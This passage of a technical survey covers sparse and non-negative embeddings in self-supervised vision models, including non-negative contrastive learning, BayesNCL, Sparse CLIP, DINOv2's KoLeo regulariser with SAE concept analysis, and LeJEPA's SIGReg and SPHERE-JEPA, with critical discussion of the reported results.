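Suppose a collection has two cat pictures and two dog pictures, all equally common, and partners always show the same species. The loss is lowest when pictures of the same species have a dot product of 2 and pictures of different species have a dot product of 0. One solution puts cats at (1.41, 0) and dogs at (0, 1.41), so each coordinate stands for one species. A picture showing both a cat and a dog would lie at (0.71, 0.71).

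Rotating everything by 45 degrees moves the cats to (1, 1), the dogs to (−1, 1) and the mixed picture to (0, 1). The dot products don't change, so neither does the loss. But the first coordinate now measures "cat minus dog", which is zero both for a picture with both animals and for a picture with neither, and the second measures "cat plus dog". The −1 breaks the non-negativity rule. Even a one-degree rotation would give either the cats or the dogs a slightly negative coordinate, so the only change the rule still allows is swapping the two axes.

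Wang and colleagues prove the general version for data with m hidden classes and an embedding with m coordinates. The optimal coordinate for class c is P(c|x)/√P(c), the probability that image x belongs to the class divided by the square root of the class's frequency. This solution is unique, apart from the order of the coordinates, if every class has at least one image that belongs to it alone. Such an image lies on its class's axis, so any rotation that keeps the embedding non-negative must send each axis to a direction without negative entries. These m directions remain perpendicular, and perpendicular non-negative vectors share no nonzero coordinates. With only m coordinates available, each direction must lie along a different axis, so the rotation can only reorder the axes.

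If no example belongs purely to one class, the embeddings can again be partly rotated without changing the loss. For example, if every picture were a 60/40 or 40/60 mixture of cat and dog, the embeddings would lie at 34 and 56 degrees, and we could rotate them by up to 34 degrees either way without producing a negative number. The result is also weaker when there are more coordinates than classes. With three coordinates, cats could sit at (1, 1, 0) and dogs at (0, 0, 1.41), which has the same loss as giving each species one coordinate. Each coordinate would still represent only one species, but two of them would represent cats.

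The hidden classes depend on how the photographs are altered. If crops of different cats never look alike, each photograph is its own class, and each ideal coordinate would represent a single photograph.

### Sparsity and class consistency

Non-negativity also changes how repulsion can separate vectors. Two non-negative vectors are perpendicular only if they share no active coordinate, because no negative product can cancel a positive one. Random vectors with all coordinates positive have an average cosine of about 0.64 if the values follow the positive half of a normal distribution centered at zero. If only a random tenth of the coordinates is active in each vector, the average falls to about 0.06. An encoder can therefore lower the repulsion term by setting coordinates to zero.

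Wang and colleagues made the features non-negative by adding a ReLU to the end of SimCLR's projector. On CIFAR-10, about 90% of the coordinates were zero for any given image, compared with almost none in ordinary SimCLR. With the spectral loss, 70% were zero. The ReLU also left some coordinates at zero for every image, 86 of 512 in one case.

With the non-negative method, the images that most strongly activated a coordinate usually belonged to the same class, whereas in ordinary SimCLR they mixed classes such as deer and aeroplanes. Wang and colleagues measured this with class consistency, the share of images activating a coordinate that belong to the most common class among them. *Bayesian Gated Non-Negative Contrastive Learning* (Cui, Zhang and Hu, 2026) reports average class consistency of 53.8% on CIFAR-10 and 14.9% on ImageNet-100 for the non-negative method, compared with 10% and 1%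 for the ordinary one.

The ordinary method's scores reveal little about its coordinates. The measure counts a coordinate as active when its absolute value exceeds 0.00001, so every coordinate of a dense embedding is active on every image, and the score must equal one divided by the number of classes. Rarely active coordinates, in contrast, get high scores regardless of what the images show. A coordinate that is active on only two images scores at least 50%.

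Other measurements are mixed. Wang and colleagues estimated how much information each coordinate holds that the others lack. The constraint raised this score from 0.69 to 3.87 for the 100 best coordinates, but barely changed it for all coordinates together (0.47 to 0.48). On dSprites, a set of simple drawn shapes with known factors, the constraint raised a standard score for matching coordinates to factors from 0.037 to 0.065 out of 1. That is still far from recovering the true factors, though SimCLR's usual image alterations may be poorly suited to such drawings.

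Readable coordinates help with shortening embeddings. Keeping the 512 most active of 2,048 coordinates left accuracy on ImageNet-100 at 68.9%, while keeping a random 512 lowered it to 64.3%. Ordinary embeddings lost only 0.6 points when a random 512 were kept, because their information is spread over all coordinates.

The constraint applies only to the embeddings, so nothing makes the axes of the representation before the projector interpretable. Linear probe accuracy on that representation still improved slightly, from 68.7% to 69.4% on ImageNet-100.

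### The bird, the plane and the shared sky

Cui and colleagues object that repulsion damages concepts that different classes share. Suppose three coordinates stand for "bird", "plane" and "sky". A bird against the sky is (1, 0, 1), a plane against the sky is (0, 1, 1), and their cosine is 0.5. Halving the sky coordinate in both reduces the cosine to 0.2, so repulsion favours a smaller sky coordinate. Attraction favours keeping the sky coordinate, because both crops of the bird photograph show sky. An ordinary embedding, which allows negative coordinates, can avoid this conflict by placing the bird at (1, 1) and the plane at (−1, 1). These vectors are perpendicular even though both have a sky coordinate of 1.

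This worsens a problem described in the section on factors. With uniformity losses in general, keeping common features raises the loss the most.

Cui and colleagues argue that the two opposing forces make the gradient on shared coordinates fluctuate, which prevents those coordinates from specialising. On CIFAR-100, coordinates with more variable gradients had lower class consistency, with a correlation of −0.64 after 100 epochs. But this seems to be explained by how often each coordinate is active, which had a correlation of 0.74 with gradient variance and −0.91 with consistency. The product of these two correlations is −0.67, so frequency alone would produce the observed link even if gradient variance had no effect on consistency. Frequency also limits consistency by definition, since with 100 equal classes, a coordinate that is active on 10% of images cannot have a consistency above 10%.

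The proposed remedy, BayesNCL, adds a small network that selects which coordinates enter the loss for each image. The network computes a probability for every coordinate and sets the coordinate to zero if its probability is below 0.5. A penalty keeps these probabilities near a chosen value.

| Method | Consistency, CIFAR-10 | Consistency, CIFAR-100 | Consistency, ImageNet-100 | Probe accuracy, ImageNet-100 |
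|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary contrastive | 10.0% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 68.3% |
| Non-negative | 53.8% | 9.9% | 14.9% | 69.6% |
| Non-negative, strongest coordinates only | 51.8% | 12.3% | 14.3% | 70.1% |
| BayesNCL | 56.5% | 22.0% | 36.1% | 70.4% |

Keeping only the strongest coordinates does not reproduce the gain, so the choice of coordinates matters. The size of the improvement is less certain, because the 36.1% comes from an embedding with 2,048 coordinates, and BayesNCL scored between 22% and 25% with 512, 1,024 and 4,096. Larger batches of 4,096 images also doubled the plain non-negative method's consistency on CIFAR-100 to 20.0%, close to BayesNCL's 22.3%, but required much more computation.

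The theory behind the gates does not fit the settings that worked. Cui and colleagues prove that the penalty closes the gate on very common features, but their proof considers only the penalty for an open gate. On the CIFAR datasets, the target probability was 0.8, so the penalty is log(1/0.8), or 0.22, for a gate that is always open and log(1/0.2), or 1.61, for one that is always closed. Since the penalty is lower for open gates, the contrastive loss must be closing some of them. Targets between 0.1 and 0.4, which make the penalty lower for closed gates, gave a consistency of only 6% to 7% on CIFAR-100, below that of the method without gates.

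BayesNCL also resolves the conflict over the sky by dropping it from the comparison, which does not help with finding "sky" in the embedding. The gates often closed a coordinate that responded to grids, such as cages, window screens and keyboards. People can easily recognise that concept, but it scores low on class consistency because it occurs in many classes. To check whether background information survives, Cui and colleagues trained a linear classifier to identify the backgrounds of bird photographs. It was right 93.4% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the method without gates. Such probes normally use the representation before the projector, where the gates do not act.

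### CLIP with 55,296 coordinates

*Sparse CLIP*, a January 2026 paper from Meta and the University of Oxford, widens CLIP's final layer from 768 to 55,296 outputs and adds a ReLU after it. The loss still compares images with captions, and training starts from scratch on 2.2 billion pairs.

Both changes are necessary. In smaller trial runs, adding the ReLU without increasing the width lowered accuracy, and increasing the width without the ReLU did not help. It is unsurprising that width alone did not help, because a linear layer cannot turn 768 numbers into more than 768 independent ones. With the ReLU, the final layer has the same form as the encoder half of a sparse autoencoder. Each of its 55,296 outputs corresponds to one direction in a 768-dimensional space, so these directions are still in superposition. No term in the loss pushes them apart.

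The table compares the dense baseline with two sparse models. "Zero-shot" means that, without further training, the model picks the class whose name has the embedding closest to the image's.

| Measure | Dense | Sparse | Sparser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active coordinates | 100% | 0.66% | 0.47% |
| Zero-shot accuracy, average of six datasets | 75.1% | 75.6% | 75.1% |
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 77.0% |
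| ImageNet-A (photographs chosen to be hard) | 67.8% | 71.9% | 70.9% |
| Objects cropped from COCO photographs | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |
| Right caption ranked first | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Right image ranked first | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |

The sparse model's higher zero-shot average depends on ImageNet-A. Without that dataset, the dense model leads 76.6% to 76.4%. Still, the sparse model performs about as well as the dense one with only about 365 active coordinates per input. Adding an SAE to a smaller CLIP model after training lowered that model's average from 57.5% to 56.6%.

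Image-caption matching worsened, more so in the sparser model. The paper suggests that sparse embeddings focus on the main subject of an image, while COCO captions usually mention several things. This focus would also explain the better results on cropped objects. Suppressing shared backgrounds, as in the sky example, could have the same effect, but the paper does not test either explanation.

The two sparse models differ in the cap on the logit scale, which is 1 divided by the temperature. CLIP multiplies cosines by this scale before computing the loss. The sparse model used a cap of 50, and the sparser one used a cap of 40. In the trial runs, a cap of 20 made the embeddings even sparser but substantially lowered accuracy.

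*Sparse CLIP* does not fully explain this effect, but the form of the loss suggests a possible explanation. For the right caption to have a probability of one half against 32,000 wrong ones that are all equally similar to the image, its cosine similarity to the image must exceed theirs by ln(32,000) divided by the logit scale. The required gap is 0.10 at a scale of 100, 0.26 at 40 and 0.52 at 20. Non-negative image embeddings can widen the gap by sharing fewer active coordinates with the embeddings of the wrong captions.

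Most coordinates respond to both images and text, unlike the atoms that Papadimitriou and colleagues extracted from CLIP's ordinary embeddings. Non-negativity makes this sharing almost unavoidable, because if images and captions used separate coordinates, every image would have a cosine of zero with its own caption. The coordinates were already shared after 1% of training, but their meanings could still change. One coordinate responded first to goatees, then to the actor Ryan Gosling and finally to the footballer David Beckham.

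Shared coordinates are also easy to name. The researchers ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and labelled each coordinate with the words that activated it most. A "British" coordinate responded to pictures of British currency, buildings and food, and the words that activated it were mainly city names.

### Clarity scores against sparse autoencoders

To compare these coordinates with SAE atoms, *Sparse CLIP* uses a score called Clarity. It computes the average cosine similarity between the images that activate each coordinate or atom above 0.001, then averages the results over all those active on at least two images. The similarities are computed between image embeddings from OpenAI's original CLIP encoder.

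| Model | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images | Active per ImageNet image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset baseline | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| Prisma SAE | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| Daujotas SAE | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparser model | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

The sparser model beats the baseline on ImageNet by about twice as much as either SAE does. It also had 86% of its coordinates active on at least some images, compared with 45% and 41% of the atoms in the two SAEs.

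Several things besides built-in sparsity could explain the higher Clarity. The metric uses CLIP to measure image similarity, so a coordinate scores well if it groups images as CLIP does, even by a feature to which CLIP gives too much weight. The threshold counts weak activations the same as strong ones, which lowers the score of an SAE with thousands of weakly active atoms even if the images that activate each atom most strongly are similar. The Prisma SAE was also built on a smaller encoder trained on different data. A fairer test would train an SAE of the same width on the paper's own dense model and measure similarity with a different encoder, such as DINOv2.

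The accuracy results are also confounded, because the wider layer adds 14% to the image encoder's parameters. The paper leaves open whether the gains come from these extra parameters or from sparsity. The trial runs cannot separate the two, because widening a purely linear layer adds parameters without letting the embeddings use more dimensions. A dense model with an equally wide nonlinear output would be a better control.

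A theoretical result suggests some advantage to building sparsity in. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that a simplified SAE generally cannot recover features in superposition unless the features are extremely sparse. In one example, three features with strengths 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3 share two dimensions, and the SAE returns 0.3, 0 and 0. Sparse CLIP's loss acts directly on its sparse coordinates, so they don't need to be reconstructed afterwards. But this does not guarantee that each coordinate matches one concept, and Wang and colleagues' uniqueness theorem does not establish whether it does for an embedding this wide.

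### Steering through the sparse coordinates

For the steering test, the researchers connected the sparser image encoder to the language model Llama 3.1 8B and asked it to name the main subject of each of ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. They used the text encoder to find the coordinates that responded most to the correct label and set them to zero. They then raised the coordinates for another label, chosen at random, to a fixed value.

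The answers moved away from the correct label and towards the new one, and the effect grew with the number of coordinates changed. At high values, however, changing more coordinates often produced abnormally long, broken answers. Changing one or two coordinates with a value of 2.0 worked best. In individual examples, this changed a dog to a cat in the description or removed a mention of a password.

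This is direct evidence that the coordinates influence the model's answers about an image. The test included no SAE, so it does not show that the coordinates steer better than SAE atoms. Answer length is also a crude measure of side effects, because a change to "dog" could alter the description of the background without making the answer longer.

### Readable neurons in language models

Recent work on language models suggests that axes can be readable without a contrastive loss. A nonlinear function acts on each neuron in a model's MLP layers separately, which gives these layers a privileged basis. Cammarata (October 2026) argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that most neurons are understandable and that researchers misread the early evidence for superposition. In an updated version of the image classifier InceptionV1, with the same size and training data as the original, 99% to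 100% of last-layer neurons were easy to interpret. For language models, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined what neurons add to the output in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. They found that a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron can meet this condition and still respond to more than one concept. For example, one neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking tool and for the author of a Gospel. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a set of features as SAE atoms. Scale may complicate these findings, however. In tests of 23 open models, inneratom-ai (2026) found in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* that larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons for each token but a larger number of them,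 about twenty times as many in the largest Gemma 3 model as in the smallest.

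## DINOv2: an encoder with a repulsion term and its 32,000 concepts

Meta's image encoder DINOv2 learns from photographs without labels, captions or negative pairs, but its loss includes a small repulsion term, KoLeo, which pushes each image's embedding away from its nearest neighbour in the batch. Fel and colleagues extracted 32,000 concepts from this encoder and found that their directions crowd together more than random directions do. It is unknown whether KoLeo influences this crowding.

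### Pushing away the nearest neighbour

DINOv2 is a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes a vector, or token, for each patch, plus a class token for the whole image. Training uses two versions of the network, a student and a teacher, which receive different crops of the same photograph. The teacher's weights are a moving average of the student's. A projector converts each class token into scores for about 128,000 learned prototypes, and the student learns to match the teacher's scores. A second loss trains the student to match the teacher's scores for patches that are masked in the student's input.

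*DINOv2* (2023) adds KoLeo to these losses with a weight of 0.1. The term scales the n class tokens in a batch to length 1 and computes

−(1/n) Σᵢ log dᵢ,

where dᵢ is the distance from class token i to its nearest neighbour. The name comes from Kozachenko and Leonenko, whose estimate of a distribution's entropy rises with the average of log dᵢ. On a hypersphere, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy.

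For four points in a square on a unit circle, every nearest neighbour is 1.41 away and the KoLeo loss is −0.35. If the points form two pairs, at 0, 10, 180 and 190 degrees, the nearest neighbours are 0.17 away and the loss is 1.75. The loss is also 1.75 for one group at 0, 10, 20 and 30 degrees, because it depends only on each point's distance to its nearest neighbour. The difference between one group and two pairs does matter over many random batches, because an image from a large group is more likely to share a batch with a close neighbour.

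The logarithm makes the push proportional to 1/dᵢ, so two nearly identical class tokens repel each other very strongly. With Wang and Isola's uniformity loss, by contrast, the push between two points approaches zero as the distance between them does.

KoLeo acts on the class token before the projector, so it spreads out part of the representation that people use, whereas SimCLR spreads out embeddings that it later discards. Besides using KoLeo, DINOv2 guards against collapse by balancing the teacher's scores within each batch, so that the images cannot all match the same few prototypes.

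### Training with and without KoLeo

To measure the effect of KoLeo, *DINOv2* compares two encoders that differ only in this term.

| Test | Without KoLeo | With KoLeo |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet class, linear probe | 85.3% | 85.8% |
| ImageNet-A class, linear probe | 70.6% | 72.8% |
| Segmentation (ADE20k), linear layer | 47.2 | 47.1 |
| Finding photographs of the same Oxford landmark | 55.6 | 63.9 |

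The largest gain is in retrieval, which ranks images by their distance from a query. A separate experiment that added changes one at a time to an older method shows the same pattern. KoLeo raised nearest-neighbour accuracy on ImageNet by 2.3 points, more than any other change, and linear-probe accuracy by 0.6. It therefore improves the distances between images more than the linear separation of classes. Performance on segmentation, which uses the patch tokens to assign a category to every part of an image, did not change noticeably.

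*DINOv3* (2025) keeps KoLeo's weight at 0.1 in an encoder with 6.7 billion parameters, but computes the loss in groups of only 16 images. In 4,096 dimensions, 16 random unit vectors have a KoLeo loss of about −0.33, and the best possible arrangement, a regular simplex, has −0.38. Multiplied by the weight, the difference is less than 0.005. Once the images in a group are as far apart as random vectors, spreading them further therefore barely lowers the weighted loss. *Learning the Shared Latent Structure of Cryo-EM Inverse Problems* (2026), which applies the DINOv3 losses to electron microscopy, uses the same weight.

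Patch tokens needed a separate remedy. As training continued, ImageNet accuracy kept improving, but segmentation got worse after about 200,000 steps. Patches became similar to unrelated patches in the same image and to the class token. *DINOv3* counters this with Gram anchoring, which penalises

‖X_S X_Sᵀ − X_G X_Gᵀ‖².

The rows of X_S are the student's patch tokens, scaled to length 1, and those of X_G come from an earlier version of the teacher. Each matrix product contains the cosines between all pairs of patches, so the tokens may rotate together but must keep their similarities. With the best settings, the segmentation score rose from 50.3 to 55.7, while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%. Good geometry among class tokens evidently does not guarantee it among patch tokens.

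### Which concepts each task uses

Fel and colleagues studied the base version of DINOv2, which has 768 dimensions and produces 261 tokens per image: 256 for patches, one class token and four registers, which are extra tokens for global processing. They used 1.4 million ImageNet photographs to train an SAE with 32,000 atoms, eight of them active per token, which reconstructed over 88% of the variance. To make the dictionary more reproducible, they required each atom to be a weighted average of real representations, which they approximated with 128,000 cluster centres.

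They then used linear probes to find out which atoms matter for classification, segmentation and depth estimation. If a probe reads h along the direction w, and the SAE approximates h as the sum of zᵢdᵢ, the reading is approximately

Σᵢ zᵢ (w·dᵢ).

An atom's average contribution is therefore its average activation times its dot product with w. Classification used a wide range of atoms, and segmentation and depth estimation used smaller, more compact groups. The 50 most important atoms for segmentation all responded to object boundaries. Those for depth fell into three main families, which responded to perspective lines, shadows and changes in texture, although many responded to a mixture.

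For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, one of the three most important atoms was active everywhere except on the animal. Fel and colleagues call these "Elsewhere" concepts. By masking random parts of the photographs, they found that the atom's activation depended mainly on the animal. A heatmap of this atom would highlight the grass around a rabbit and wrongly suggest that the encoder recognises rabbits by their background. Naming an atom by where it is active can therefore be misleading, even if the atom is perfectly consistent.

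Hundreds of atoms were active only on the registers and responded to properties of the whole image, such as lighting or motion blur. Only one was active exclusively on the class token, and it was active for every image. Three other atoms were active throughout the dataset and indicated whether a patch was on the left, right or bottom of the image. These three do not fit the idea that every concept is sparse.

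### More coherent than random directions

Fel and colleagues compared the dictionary with two other sets of 32,000 directions in 768 dimensions, one random and one optimized for six hours of GPU time to spread the directions as evenly as possible. The optimized set reached a coherence of 0.066, between the Welch bound of 0.036 and the 0.21 typical of random directions. The learned dictionary was less evenly spread than the random set, with more pairs at large positive or negative cosines. Its atoms were also concentrated in some parts of the space, leaving other directions nearly empty.

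Fel and colleagues conclude that the dictionary became more coherent as the SAE trained, but they use random vectors as a stand-in for its starting point. This is questionable because the SAE's atoms must be averages of real representations, so they cannot point in every direction. The training objective may also contribute to the coherence, since, as they point out, squared reconstruction error favours placing more atoms where the representations vary most. An unconstrained SAE trained on the same tokens would help show how much of the coherence comes from DINOv2.

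Some pairs of atoms pointed in nearly opposite directions and represented opposing patterns, such as white and black shirts or vertical and horizontal lines. These pairs alone bring the coherence close to 1. They are evidence against an evenly spread dictionary, but not against superposition in general, since Elhage and colleagues' toy networks also formed opposite pairs. An SAE also needs two atoms to represent both ends of an axis, because its activations are never negative.

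The 100 most important atoms for each task were also more similar to one another than randomly chosen atoms from the dictionary were. A penalty that forced all atoms apart might therefore break up groups that are used for the same task.

How often two atoms were active together explained little of this closeness. Its correlation with their dot product was only 0.28, which accounts for 8% of the variation. In Prieto and colleagues' word networks, by contrast, words that occurred together often had similar directions. The SAE may hide some of this effect in DINOv2, because only eight atoms are active per token and activating two near-duplicates at once would usually add little.

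### Concepts as regions around archetypes

As an alternative to concepts as directions, Fel and colleagues propose the Minkowski representation hypothesis. It treats concepts as regions around landmark points, called archetypes. One group of archetypes might represent animals and another colours. Each active group contributes a weighted average of its archetypes, with weights that are never negative and add up to 1, and the representation is the sum of these averages. For a brown rabbit, it might be

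(0.8 rabbit + 0.2 fox) + (0.9 brown + 0.1 white).

The weighted averages of the archetypes in a group fill a convex region with archetypes at its corners. The Minkowski sum of these regions is the set of all points you can get by adding one point from each region.

The architecture gives some support to this idea. An attention head computes a weighted average of vectors, again with non-negative weights that sum to 1, and the layer adds the outputs of several heads. Fel and colleagues prove that this produces points in a Minkowski sum. But the vectors that a head averages depend on the image, so the proof does not show that different images share the same archetypes. The proof also does not cover the nonlinear layer that follows attention.

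Their experiments are suggestive, and they describe the evidence as preliminary:

- Just ten archetypes per image reconstructed its tokens with less error than the SAE. However, the method fitted these archetypes to one image at a time, while the SAE used the same dictionary for all images.
- A straight line between two tokens soon moved away from real representations, whereas a path through neighbouring tokens stayed close to them. The second result is partly built in, because the path passes through real tokens. The first is ambiguous, since a Minkowski sum of convex regions is itself convex and contains every straight line between its points. It fits the hypothesis if different tokens use different groups of archetypes.
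- After clustering, the archetypes formed groups that tended to be active together, as the hypothesis predicts.

Linear probes cannot settle the question, because a plane can separate any two bounded convex regions that do not touch or overlap.

If the hypothesis is right, steering should move a representation towards an archetype and stop there. Ordinary steering adds αv with no limit on α. In the rabbit example, steering towards "fox" means adding α(fox − rabbit), and the "rabbit" weight reaches zero at α = 0.8. A larger α would make that weight negative and move the representation outside the animal region. Fel and colleagues suggest that such overshooting could explain why the benefits of steering level off or reverse at high strengths, but this still needs to be tested experimentally.

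Finding the regions is also difficult, because different sets of regions can have the same sum. For example, a regular hexagon is the sum of two triangles pointing in opposite directions, but also the sum of three line segments. Someone who sees only the hexagon cannot tell whether there are two concepts with three archetypes each or three concepts with two each. Fel and colleagues suggest using attention weights and earlier layers to resolve the ambiguity. They presented the work at ICLR in 2026, but no independent test of the hypothesis seems to have appeared.

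### What KoLeo can and cannot explain

Nobody seems to have repeated the concept analysis on a DINOv2 model trained without KoLeo. The dictionary is also only indirect evidence about its effect, because KoLeo acts only on class tokens, which are one in 261 of the tokens the SAE reconstructs. KoLeo could still affect the patch tokens, since all tokens pass through the same network, but the unchanged segmentation score suggests that this effect is small.

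*DINOv2* trains the base model to imitate the largest model, which was itself trained with KoLeo. Removing the KoLeo term only from the base model's training could therefore leave some of its influence in place.

Photographs with widely spaced embeddings can still have closely aligned concept directions, as with the cats and dogs in the first section, so the coherence of the 32,000 atoms is not evidence that KoLeo failed.

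### Comparing concepts across encoders

Comparing encoders with different training objectives could provide indirect evidence. *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on the class tokens of DINOv2 and CLIP and the corresponding output of a ResNet, then trained linear classifiers on the original vectors or the SAE activations. The last column of the table averages the results on four altered versions of ImageNet, which contain new photographs, sketches, difficult photographs and artistic images.

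| Encoder | Input to the classifier | ImageNet | Altered versions, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Original | 83.2% | 67.6% |
| DINOv2 | SAE | 83.8% | 66.7% |
| CLIP | Original | 79.7% | 55.8% |
| CLIP | SAE | 81.9% | 55.4% |
| ResNet | Original | 80.1% | 32.4% |
| ResNet | SAE | 78.3% | 29.4% |

Olson and colleagues emphasise that SAE activations often generalise better to altered images, but on average the activations did slightly worse for all three encoders. For DINOv2, the whole decline comes from artistic images, where accuracy fell from 75.2% to 66.3%. DINOv2's accuracy changed little as the SAE became sparser, while CLIP's fell at high sparsity. KoLeo, which spreads these class tokens, may contribute to this difference, but the encoders also differ in their training data and in the rest of their losses.

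Olson and colleagues looked in DINOv2 for SAE atoms that match broader categories, such as whales or woodwind instruments. For each atom, they found the narrowest category in a standard hierarchy that contains every class activating it, then measured the share of that category's classes that activate the atom. Across all 40 layers of the largest model, 479 of 491,520 atoms covered more than 99% of their category, compared with six of the same number of random directions and none of the original coordinates. The SAE therefore finds broad concepts that single coordinates miss, but only about one atom in a thousand matches one.

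Monosemanticity scores, which measure how focused an atom is, are even harder to compare between encoders. The score averages the cosines between inputs that activate the same atom, so it depends on which encoder supplies those cosines. *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders* (Dokme and Vishwanath, 2026) compared DINOv2 with VideoMAE, an encoder trained on video. When each encoder supplied its own cosines, DINOv2's atoms scored between 0.32 and 0.37, and VideoMAE's scored about 0.97. When CLIP supplied the cosines for both, all the scores were between 0.67 and 0.68.

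If all clips have a cosine of 0.95 with one another in some encoder, every atom scores about 0.95, whatever activates it. In a perfectly uniform encoder, an atom that responds to random clips scores about zero. Repulsion between inputs can therefore create such a gap by lowering the score without making any concept less clear. Scoring both encoders with CLIP cosines removes this bias, but a score of 0.68 still needs a baseline, such as the average CLIP cosine between random clips. Dokme and Vishwanath conclude that scores from an encoder's own cosines are useful for comparing SAEs on that encoder, but not for comparing different encoders.

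Järve, Khajuria and colleagues (2026) compare dictionaries another way in *Feature Evolution and Migration during Vision Transformer Training*. They trained separate SAEs on different layers and training stages, then matched atoms that rank the same images in a similar order. This works even when the representations have different axes. They used the method to study how concepts move between layers during training. Dataset size had little effect on most of their measures, but they did not vary the loss.

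The same matching could compare DINOv2 with and without KoLeo. The ablation in *DINOv2* already produced a suitable pair of encoders, but no published study seems to have extracted concepts from both. The closest controlled experiment, in *On Partial Prototype Collapse in the DINO Family of Self-Supervised Methods* (2024), applies KoLeo to the prototypes instead of the images. Without KoLeo, only 1,045 of 8,192 prototypes remained distinct, while with a weight of 0.1, all of them did. Nearest-neighbour accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 72.6%. The experiment did not measure whether the additional prototypes corresponded to recognisable concepts.

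## LeJEPA, SPHERE-JEPA and PolarReg: prescribing the whole distribution

Most of the losses described so far spread embeddings evenly by pushing pairs of them apart. Some newer methods instead specify a distribution for the embeddings and penalise departures from it. *LeJEPA* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2025) uses an isotropic Gaussian, a bell curve with the same width in every direction. Later papers argue for a uniform distribution on a sphere, or for a looser target in which an embedding's length may depend on its direction.

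LeJEPA is a joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), an encoder trained to predict the embedding of one view of an input, such as a crop of a photograph, from the embedding of another. It prevents collapse solely by training the embeddings to match a target distribution, without the safeguards that earlier JEPAs need, such as a teacher network.

### The case for a Gaussian

The argument assumes that the later task is unknown during training. Suppose someone fits a linear probe to the embeddings by least squares, using noisy labels. The total variance of the errors in the probe's weights is proportional to the sum of 1/vₖ, where vₖ is the variance of the embeddings along their k-th main direction. Two directions with a variance of 1 each give a sum of 2, while variances of 1.9 and 0.1, which have the same total, give 10.5. Balestriero and LeCun prove that, for a given total variance,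 equal variances give the smallest sum.

They prove a related result for probes trained with a penalty on large weights. With a penalty of 0.1 per example, the weight along a direction of variance v shrinks to v/(v + 0.1) of its correct value. If both variances are 1, the weight shrinks by 9% along either direction. With the uneven variances, it shrinks by 50% along the weak direction but only 5% along the strong one. Equal variances therefore limit the worst-case shrinkage, but uneven ones are better for a task that depends on the strong direction.

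Many distributions have equal variance in every direction. The reason to prefer a Gaussian is its effect on predictors that average the labels of nearby embeddings. Where the density of embeddings is uneven, more neighbours lie on the denser side, which biases the average. Among distributions with the same total variance, the isotropic Gaussian minimizes this bias.

*Beyond Isotropy in JEPAs* (Jenkinson Alvarez, 2026) shows how much the case for isotropy depends on not knowing the task. If we know which directions later tasks emphasise, the best covariance is usually uneven, and in d dimensions an isotropic one can score up to d times worse. The score is the largest variance a task's target can have, not the prediction error. But every other fixed covariance has the same worst-case ratio, so the theorem gives no reason to replace isotropy with a different fixed target when the tasks are unknown.

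### SIGReg step by step

Comparing a cloud of points with a Gaussian directly is impractical in hundreds of dimensions. LeJEPA's regulariser, SIGReg (sketched isotropic Gaussian regularisation), replaces this comparison with many one-dimensional ones. By the Cramér–Wold theorem, embeddings follow the target Gaussian exactly when their projections onto every line through the origin follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and variance 1. For each batch of N embeddings, SIGReg does the following:

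1. It draws random unit vectors, 1,024 in the recommended setting.
2. It projects every embedding z onto each vector a, which gives N numbers a·z per vector.
3. It measures how far each set of N numbers is from a standard normal distribution.
4. It averages the results over all the vectors.

The third step uses the Epps–Pulley test, which computes

N ∫ |φ(t) − e^(−t²/2)|² w(t) dt.

Here φ(t) is the average of e^(it a·z) over the batch, e^(−t²/2) is the value for a standard normal distribution, and w(t) is a weight that fades as t moves away from zero. Suppose half of the projected numbers are 1 and half are −1. Their mean is 0 and their variance is 1, so they would pass a test of those two quantities. At t = 2, however, φ is −0.42, compared with 0.14 for a normal distribution. Balestriero and LeCun show that, in the limit of many directions, LeJEPA would become VICReg, the decorrelation method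 from the SimCLR section, if SIGReg tested only the mean and variance.

The full loss is λ times SIGReg plus (1 − λ) times an alignment term, with λ usually 0.05. The alignment term is the average squared distance between each view's embedding and the mean embedding of the image's large crops. The computation SIGReg requires grows linearly with batch size, whereas the number of pairs grows quadratically.

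A large vision transformer trained this way reached 79% on ImageNet with a linear probe. About 50 small networks of eight types all reached between 91.5% and 95% on a ten-class subset. The training loss had a rank correlation of about 0.85 with probe accuracy, so people can use it to compare runs without labels.

### From a Gaussian to a sphere

In high dimensions, vectors drawn from a standard Gaussian lie close to a sphere. A vector's squared length is the sum of d squared coordinates that average 1 each, so its length is about √d. The standard deviation of the length is about 0.71 however large d is, so in 256 dimensions nearly all lengths fall between 14 and 18. Scaling these vectors to length 1 gives an exactly uniform distribution on the unit hypersphere, which is also the target of Wang and Isola's uniformity loss.

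In *SPHERE-JEPA*, Nicollier, Dunitz and colleagues (2026) argue that embeddings should lie exactly on the sphere. They prove that the uniform distribution on the sphere minimises the worst-case bias of a linear probe with a penalty on large weights, a nearest-neighbour predictor, and a kernel method that weights examples by e^(κ x·y). For nearest neighbours, they find that the main part of the worst-case bias under a Gaussian distribution grows without limit as the dataset grows.

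This seems to contradict Balestriero and LeCun, but the two papers define neighbours differently. Balestriero and LeCun average all points within a fixed radius, whereas Nicollier and colleagues take a fixed number of nearest points, so the neighbourhood widens where data are sparse. A Gaussian becomes sparser away from its centre, while a uniform distribution on a sphere is equally dense everywhere. The papers also consider different families of tasks.

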